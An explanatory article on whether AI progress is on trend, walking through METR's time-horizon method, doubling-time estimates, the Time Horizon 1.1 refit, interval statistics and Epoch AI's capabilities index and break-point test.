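# Is AI progress on trend? Comparing results with forecasts of how long a task AI agents can complete

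## What it means to say that AI progress is on trend

To say that AI progress is on trend is to say that a new measurement of an AI system falls close to a line through earlier measurements. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-5. The news site Transformer, in *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, judged that the result fitted the existing exponential trend perfectly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) put the year's progress, including GPT-5, on or somewhat above trend. A reader replying in *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025) took the same test as strong evidence against the AI 2027 scenario, which forecast faster progress, because GPT-5 was far below that scenario's curve.

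None of these readers disputed the measurement, but they compared it with different trend lines. Such comparisons are common. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors search METR's chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already believed.

### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line, and take many steps to finish a task. Its time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates this from the agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks, most of which METR has also paid people to attempt while being timed.

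The success rate used to define a time horizon is called the reliability level. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because the agent succeeds that often only on easier tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two grew at nearly the same rate, so a stricter reliability level lowers the trend line without changing its slope much.

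A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ enormously.

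The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double if growth is exponential. Extrapolation means extending a fitted line beyond its data, as Kwa and colleagues did to estimate when agents would complete tasks of one working month. An out-of-sample result is one that wasn't used to fit the line. GPT-5 was out-of-sample for the March 2025 line, but not for the line METR later refitted with GPT-5 in the data. Only out-of-sample results test a forecast, and the record of such tests is short. In November 2025, METR noted that it had been making forward projections for about eight months.

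### The trend equation

An exponential trend in time horizon has the form

h(t) = h0 × 2^((t − t0)/D)

where h0 is the horizon on a starting date t0, t is a later date, and D is the doubling time in days. When D days have passed the exponent equals 1 and the horizon has doubled. Over a year the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/D).

Small changes in D have large effects. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days to models from 2019 to 2025, and METR (2026) later gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The table also includes 131 days, which is close to Redwood Research's estimate of 135 days for 2025. Each row starts from a horizon of one hour.

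| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | about 3.4 times | 3.4 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 131 days | about 7 times | 7 hours | 48 hours |
| 89 days | about 17 times | 17 hours | 295 hours |

Charts of time horizons nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal heights stand for equal ratios: the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the trend equation into

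log2 h(t) = log2 h0 + (t − t0)/D

which is a straight line in t with a slope of 1/D doublings per day. This is why, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reminds his readers, a straight line on METR's chart means exponential progress. A shorter doubling time gives a steeper line. Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, bends upward even on this scale. The scale also makes gaps look modest, since a point slightly above the line may represent twice the expected horizon.

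### Five choices behind a verdict

The claim that AI progress is "on trend" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies the metric, the baseline period, the shape of the curve, the date of comparison, and how large a gap counts as a departure.

Progress over the same months can be on trend by one metric and off trend by another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that the 80% horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined four capability metrics and found that several had accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose correctness is harder to check. Estimates on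 a single metric can also change when the models have not. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A new result should therefore be compared with a trend line from the same version of the suite.

The baseline period is the span of past results used to fit the trend line. Redwood Research estimated the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. An agent that doubled the previous best after 160 days would be ahead of the trend for the whole record but behind the most recent one. In its summer 2025 progress report, METR (2025) named its baseline when it wrote that capabilities may have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. Short baselines follow the current pace more closely, but they rest on few models.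 Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models (the most capable of their time) from 2024 and 2025, and had low confidence in a trend fitted to those alone.

METR assumes an exponential shape because linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the results up to March 2025 much less well. It also rejects a logistic, or S-shaped, curve because the early part looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in early data produce very different estimates of its ceiling. The AI 2027 curve in the dispute over GPT-5 was superexponential and showed an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it, agreed that progress looked slower than the scenario. But he replied that the plotted curve was a simplified version of the original model and that GPT-5 was not strong evidence against that model's central fast path.

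That exchange also compared an August result with a December forecast. The reader who made the comparison justified it by guessing that no bigger model would appear that year. Models are also hard to date because companies may use them internally before announcing them. Kwa and colleagues dated models by their first public announcement, but for a projection in November 2025, METR moved its starting point earlier to allow for internal use. A 60-day shift changes the expected horizon by 22% if the horizon doubles every 207 days, and by 60% if it doubles every 89 days.

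Whether a result is on trend also depends on how far it can fall from the forecast and still count. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, and called this "on-trend". The estimate fell between the predictions of two trends, one doubling every seven months and the other every four, and within the 95% confidence interval of both. It was on trend by that standard, but it could not show which of the two trends progress was following.

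### Level and slope

A result above the line may reflect a gap in level or a change in slope. A gap in level means that a model is ahead of schedule by some amount of time. For an exponential trend the lead is

lead = D × log2(observed horizon / horizon on the line)

A model with twice the time horizon that the trend predicts is one doubling ahead. That is a lead of about seven months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, but about three months if it doubles every 89 days, so a lead in months means little without the doubling time. Epoch AI, for example, places Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks.

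A change in slope means that progress has become faster or slower. Suppose a trend line that doubles every 207 days predicts a horizon of four hours, and a new model reaches eight. That result alone can't show whether the slope has changed. If the jump was a single step and the old pace resumes, the best model a year later will have a horizon of about 27 hours, when the line predicts 14, and its lead over the line will still be seven months. If the doubling time has fallen to 131 days, the best model will reach about 55 hours and the lead will have grown to 14 months.

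Several later results are needed to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace, and readers often disagree in the meantime. Redwood Research thought the faster pace of 2025 might come from a one-time jump when OpenAI released its model o3, with progress at roughly the historical rate afterwards. A year later, the blogger thezvi describes the same ambiguity in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He grants that public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

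The meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the metric. For a metric that grows exponentially, it means half the doubling time. Halving a doubling time of 207 days raises the yearly growth factor from 3.4 to 11.5, which is two years of the old growth in one. Other metrics, such as a capability index (one score per model, estimated from many benchmarks together), follow a straight line without a logarithm, so twice as fast means twice as many points a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a claim of this second type, an estimate that Anthropic's index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

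### Two kinds of interval

A confidence interval gives the range of values compatible with the data for one estimated quantity, such as one model's horizon. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The upper end is 4.7 times the lower, or 2.2 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at a pace of one doubling every 207 days.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. If the tasks in a suite are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the trend line moves up but keeps roughly the same slope. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, and gave the 207-day doubling time an interval of 166 to 240 days. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after adding the uncertainty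 in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

A prediction interval answers a different question: where should the next model fall if the trend holds? It has to allow for error in the line and also for the scatter of individual models around it. For an ordinary straight-line fit through n results on a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the line at date t is

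s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

and the standard error for a new result is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical scatter of models around the line, t̄ is their average release date, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each release date and that average. The extra 1 accounts for the new model's scatter, which more past data would not remove. With twelve models, at the middle of the data, the interval for a new result is about 3.6 times as wide as the interval for the line. Both widen as t moves into the future. A model can therefore fall outside the band around a trend line without being good evidence that the trend has changed. The formulas also assume that the models' errors are independent, which is untrue because the models are tested on the same tasks.

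METR calculated something close to a prediction interval in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It drew many plausible pairs of growth rate and current horizon from its data and projected each pair forward to April 2026. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR wanted a cautious upper bound for judging risk, assuming no major breakthrough. A result below that bound would have been compatible with either the old pace or a marked slowdown.

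### Why record-setting models are a selected sample

Trend lines for the frontier are drawn through the best models so far, and this selection affects comparisons in both directions. When several models of similar ability take a noisy test, the top scorer was probably somewhat lucky, so record scores tend to overstate ability. METR saw an extreme form of this effect when it built an imaginary "composite" agent that matched, on each task, whichever real agent had done best. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that the composite figure was biased upward because it picked the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results.

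Models that set no record almost always fall below a trend line drawn through the record-setting ones. In 2025 METR measured a time horizon of 39 minutes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when o3's was already about 90 minutes. That result reflected Gemini's abilities more than the pace of the field. Missing tests can also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. METR cautions that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent releases for which it had no time horizon.

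## METR's 2025 trend line: task length doubling every seven months

METR published the trend line behind most of these comparisons in March 2025. Models were saturating ordinary benchmarks (solving so much of a test that it no longer separated them) ever more quickly, and none of these benchmarks could measure both GPT-2, from 2019, and the models of 2025 on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues therefore converted each model's results into human working time. This required tasks lasting from seconds to hours, timed attempts by people, and repeated attempts by each model.

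### The tasks

The suite had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (short software questions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST (software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
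| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 7 | 8 hours | Write a fast routine for a graphics processor |

Kwa and colleagues added the short questions late. Their first attempt used only HCAST and RE-Bench, with nine models from 2023 and 2024, and gave a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. The estimate fell to about three months when they kept only the 2024 models. They wanted a longer record, but GPT-3 could not do any HCAST task, so METR staff wrote the SWAA questions, which take a person a few seconds, before seeing how any model answered them. The suite has few tasks between these questions and HCAST tasks of about four minutes, so it measures horizons in that range poorly.

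### Timing people

For HCAST, METR timed paid professionals working in the same computer environment as the agents. It paid them bonuses for success and speed and recorded their screens to prevent cheating. About 460 attempts produced 286 successes. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour and the ordinary average is 75 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the models' results better. They had no successful attempt to use for about 24 of the 170 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

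METR used different rules for the other two sources. It counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, and an agent succeeded if it matched the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours. METR employees answered the SWAA questions in a custom web app because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt.

### From agent runs to a time horizon

METR ran each model about eight times on each task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. The models worked through a scaffold, a program that lets a model issue commands and shows it the results. GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, so METR assigned it zeros on every task except those in SWAA.

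They then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

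Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of passing over the chance of failing) by e^β. The average β on these tasks was about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which means that the odds fall by a factor of about 1.8 per doubling. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. With β at 0.6, the formula gives these probabilities:

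| Human time for the task | Predicted success for o1 |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80% |
| 20 minutes | 64% |
| 39 minutes | 50% |
| 78 minutes | 35% |
| 8 hours | 10% |

The last row is close to o1's actual average of 7% on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. The first row is o1's 80% horizon, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Any model with a β near 0.6 will have roughly that ratio, so the similar growth of the two horizons is partly a product of the fitted curve. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), accepted that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. A model that improves on very long tasks can even have a shorter 80% horizon as a result, because its fitted curve becomes flatter.

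The logistic curve comes from the statistics of exam design, not from a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with a curve on which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs, as it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. On a set of mathematical programming problems, the two curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar time horizons.

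### From time horizons to a trend line

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Two models are enough to show how this gives a doubling time. Suppose GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of three seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour, which is 1,200 times as long. That is 10.2 doublings in 2,202 days, or one every 215 days. If GPT-2's horizon was half a second, the doubling time is 172 days. The full regression depends less on any one model, and METR considers the uncertainty about GPT-2 unimportant because the slope stays similar.

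The regression, based on about a dozen models, gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts and recalculating the horizons, which gave an interval of 166 to 240 days. Release date explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted 80% horizons from METR's data up to November 2025 and found a similar doubling time of 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8. METR's refit in January 2026 gave 196 days for the whole period.

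The linear and hyperbolic trends fitted less well. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year. To reach an hour in six years, it must add about ten minutes a year, which would have given GPT-3 a horizon of more than ten minutes in 2020. But GPT-3 failed every HCAST task. A hyperbolic trend speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date.

Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself increases, but decided that a dozen models were too few to justify the extra parameters. A double exponential that accelerates only slightly looks the same as an exponential. The 2025 data therefore favoured exponential growth over linear growth or an imminent explosion, but could not rule out slight acceleration. Kwa and colleagues expected growth to become faster than exponential if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), because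 a system able to do every task an expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon.

### The forecast for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to produce value after about that long, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as they do. A month is eight doublings from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, the rate they used for illustration, agents would reach one month 4.8 years after o1, in the autumn of 2029.

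METR's central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If growth instead followed the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, the researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2027. The interval accounts for noise in the data and some choices of method. It doesn't account for the chance that the trend changes or that benchmark results don't carry over to real work, which the researchers considered larger sources of uncertainty. They thought that training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, and that limits on computing power would slow it.

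The same example shows why forecasters care more about the trend's slope than its level. Agents would reach the month-long horizon 0.6 years later if every horizon were half as long as METR measured, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

### The same method on other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR checked whether the trend was specific to its own tasks. It used published scores on nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments, and measured or estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people. Where it had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted h and β as before. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's original suite, this shortcut gave horizons that were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two.

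On benchmarks of science questions, competition mathematics and programming, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, with a recent doubling time of about four months. Agents that operate a computer through its screen or a web browser had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, which were about two years behind but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software, which METR assessed by a different method, doubled about every 20 months. No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

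The method failed where the time humans needed for a task poorly predicted its difficulty. Models did only slightly worse on questions about hour-long videos than on those about short clips, so a horizon measured in minutes of video would mean little. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether o1 could do it.

The study is good evidence that rapid exponential growth extends beyond METR's tasks, but weaker evidence about work in general. METR warned that people may build benchmarks mostly in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make progress look faster than it is. It also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

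### Objections that mainly affect the level

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued that the tasks are too artificial to show much about real work. A program scores every task, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and no other people or agents are involved. Kwa and colleagues had raised the same concerns and rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or a changing environment. Witkin pointed out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thought this should have been the main result.

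That low score is partly due to length, because messier tasks tend to be longer. After allowing for length, Kwa and colleagues found that each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half, which suggests that messiness lowers the trend line without changing its slope. However, the study did not test the messiest kinds of work. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

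Messiness can also hurt people more than agents. METR made one task, finding a fact in a set of documents, messier by scrambling the file names and giving less information about what to look for. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact report name given in the instructions, failed to find it, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

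Familiarity with a project makes a larger difference. On several real problems from one of METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the project. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', so METR compares a two-hour horizon to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer.

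If every horizon had to be divided by 5 to 18 to represent the work of an experienced insider, agents would reach any given horizon 16 to 28 months later, assuming one doubling every 207 days, but the slope would be the same. The true correction for METR's suite is probably smaller, since METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge.

Witkin's most serious complaint was that the sample of people who set the times was too small and biased to show how long software engineers in general take. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and he calculated that there were only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. That is a good reason to doubt that the horizon reflects how long the average engineer would take. METR agrees that top engineers would be faster, and says that different reasonable conventions could change horizons by more than 25%.

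But if METR's contractors were slower than typical engineers by the same factor on every task, the line would be too high but the doubling time would still be right. Random errors also matter little, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. METR found that adding random noise to the human times had little effect on the trend, which agrees with ErnestScribbler's later check.

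### Objections that could affect the slope

A timing error changes the slope if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones. If METR's times for hour-long tasks were twice as long as they should be, but its times for the shortest questions were right, one of the 10.2 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be real, and the doubling time would rise from 215 days to about 240. The same error would have a larger effect over a shorter period. METR measured only 2.6 doublings between Claude 3 Opus and o1, released nine months apart in 2024, and removing one would lengthen the doubling time by 60%.

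METR's results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, contain this kind of error. The benchmark's task lengths come from annotators' estimates, and METR converted the category "less than 15 minutes" to 3.9 minutes. When METR paid people to do four of these repairs, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two longer repairs took about as long as the annotators had estimated. Underestimating the easy tasks shortens the horizons of weaker models most, which makes progress look faster. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, horizons grew sixfold on METR's own tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes, but more than sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified, from 50 seconds to 51 minutes.

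This supports Witkin's reply, in a comment at Transformer, to readers who cited the July 2025 study. He said that the other benchmarks share the flaws of METR's suite and that annotators guessed many of the task times. *Think Fast* (2026) found a related effect for a different measure, the length of task that models can do without first writing out their reasoning. Keeping only tasks with real human times lengthened the doubling time, although few tasks remained and the uncertainty was large. The short doubling times on other benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about pace than METR's own result. However, most of the longest tasks in METR's suite also lack human times, and METR says an error there could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

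The way METR paid people could bias the slope in either direction. Witkin noted that they earned $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly paid more, although they also received bonuses for speed. If people stretched out the longer tasks most, METR's slope is too steep. Kwa and colleagues worried more that the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and move to ones where they could earn more. Since only successful attempts count, the recorded time for a hard task may come from the few people who happened to find it easy. Hard tasks would then take longer than METR estimates, and models would be improving faster than its trend line shows. People failed more than half the time on many of the longer tasks, so this bias could be substantial.

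Witkin also raised contamination, meaning that models may have seen test material in training. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the suite to METR's published risk ratings. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and ten more had public tasks but no public solutions. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions than older ones, their progress will look too fast. METR's comparison on its own software project is somewhat reassuring, because those problems were new to the models and the results were still consistent with the fitted curves. But it covered only a few problems and three models.

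The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven guide to its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that human time predicted agents' success well across METR's suite as a whole, but only weakly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. A jump in horizon within that range may not mean the same improvement as a jump elsewhere. Many of the best models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in that range, from 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 29 for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this weakness matters most for claims about how fast AI improved in those years. In a March review of its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) thought that separating a task's difficulty from its human time was unlikely to move horizons outside their existing intervals. Above an hour, the main problem is a shortage of tasks. The suite had only 14 that take between one and four hours,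 according to *How to game the METR plot*.

### Human reliability also falls with task length

METR's method uses the same success threshold for tasks of every length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to their paid human participants, the 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. GPT-5 exceeded that in August 2025, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A fixed 50% threshold may therefore understate agents' abilities relative to people's, because an agent that succeeds on 30% of very long tasks could still be more reliable than the people METR tested.

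An alternative is to find the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. The agent is more reliable below that length and people are more reliable above it. Setting the two logistic formulas equal gives

log2 t* = (β_a × log2 h_a − β_p × log2 h_p) / (β_a − β_p)

where t* is the crossing point, h_a and β_a describe the agent, and h_p and β_p describe people. Take an agent with GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and people with a horizon of 90 minutes and a gentler slope of 0.4. (The slopes are illustrative.) The curves cross at about 5.3 hours, more than twice the agent's 50% horizon.

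The crossing point also grows faster than the agent's 50% horizon. With these slopes, it grows eightfold each time the horizon doubles, so if the horizon doubles every 207 days, the crossing point doubles every 69. If the agent's slope approaches the human one, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity.

This approach is weak because it depends heavily on how reliable people are. Kwa and colleagues considered a human horizon of 1.5 hours much too low, since many people failed because they lacked the right expertise or gave up for reasons that would not apply to a model. They would have expected about eight hours, the most METR paid people to spend on a task. Using eight hours instead of 1.5 in the example moves the crossing point from 5.3 hours to 11 minutes.

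## Did progress speed up in 2024? Refitting the line with newer data

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues suspected that models since 2024 were improving faster than their seven-month trend, but they had too few of those models to tell. METR refitted the line in January 2026 with newer models and more tasks, and the apparent speed-up grew. Some of that increase came from the new tasks, so it helps to check METR's result against a measure built from other tests.

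### Time Horizon 1.1

For its new set of measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15, and revised the description or the human time of another 53, which left a suite of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These longer tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others.

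METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the line that starts in 2019 combines its old estimates for those three with the new ones. The table gives the doubling times, with METR's intervals where it stated them.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
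| 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

Changing only the start date of the fit raises the estimated yearly growth factor from 3.6 to 17. On both suites, the doubling time falls each time the older models are dropped, as it would if progress had sped up. If time horizons had grown at a steady rate since 2019, the start date would affect the estimate only through noise. The 2024 line is the least certain of the three because it is fitted to fewer than eleven record-setting models and has no stated uncertainty interval.

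The new tasks also made the recent trend steeper for the same models. On the old suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. That is 4.0 doublings in 640 days, or one every 159 days. On the new suite, the two models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 109 days.

METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the new line measures a slightly different quantity. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks that would have kept the spread consistent. The new doubling time since 2023 falls inside the old interval, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely fresh set of tasks, and about two thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one.

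At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. On the old tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR ran three models in both programs on the new suite, and each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes. METR therefore attributes most of the difference in its estimates to the change in tasks and to random noise.

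### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A measure built from other tests can show whether the speed-up is limited to METR's suite. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both, so the index can still measure progress after models saturate any one benchmark.

The method comes from exam design, like METR's. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

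score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, which is its ECI value, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D the expected score is 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, with C in the place of the logarithm of the time horizon and D in the place of the logarithm of the human time. But METR finds out how hard a task is by timing people, while Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the models' scores alone.

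Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 0.2. A model that scores 88% on one and 12% on the other is 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart in difficulty. A later model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark is 10 points more capable than the earlier model, even if nobody has tested it on the easier one.

Real benchmarks differ in slope. On WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it is useful over a narrower range of abilities.

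The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. The model is based on the assumption that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A claim of acceleration depends on this assumption because it compares gains low on the scale with gains higher up.

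The index also has practical weaknesses. AI companies supply some of the scores and may choose flattering ones, and they can train models to do well on familiar benchmarks. Scores also change whenever Epoch AI refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 with data up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in the September 2026 edition. A high score doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of the top two models on the index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in which neither met the standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff.

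### Testing for a break point

A steep line through recent models is not enough to show that the pace has changed. Short stretches of noisy data are often steeper than the whole by chance, and an analyst who tries several start dates will probably find one that looks dramatic. A break-point test compares a curve that changes slope with one that does not. The simplest curve of this kind is

y(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

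The last term is zero before the date τ, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted this curve to the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one that gave the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, an 85% increase in the rate.

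A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a fair comparison has to penalise the extra flexibility. Two common scores do this:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve, k is the number of quantities the researchers estimated, and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better.

| Curve | k | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
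| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The data support the bent line 13.5 times as strongly as the straight one on AIC, and 5.7 times as strongly on BIC. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, the bent line scored better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence of a speed-up. The test counts the break date as one extra quantity, although the researchers searched thousands of dates. If the search were penalised as two more quantities, AIC would still narrowly favour the bent line (47.6 to 48.8), but BIC would favour the straight one (52.7 to 50.4). The size and date of the change are also uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found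 a smaller speed-up, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

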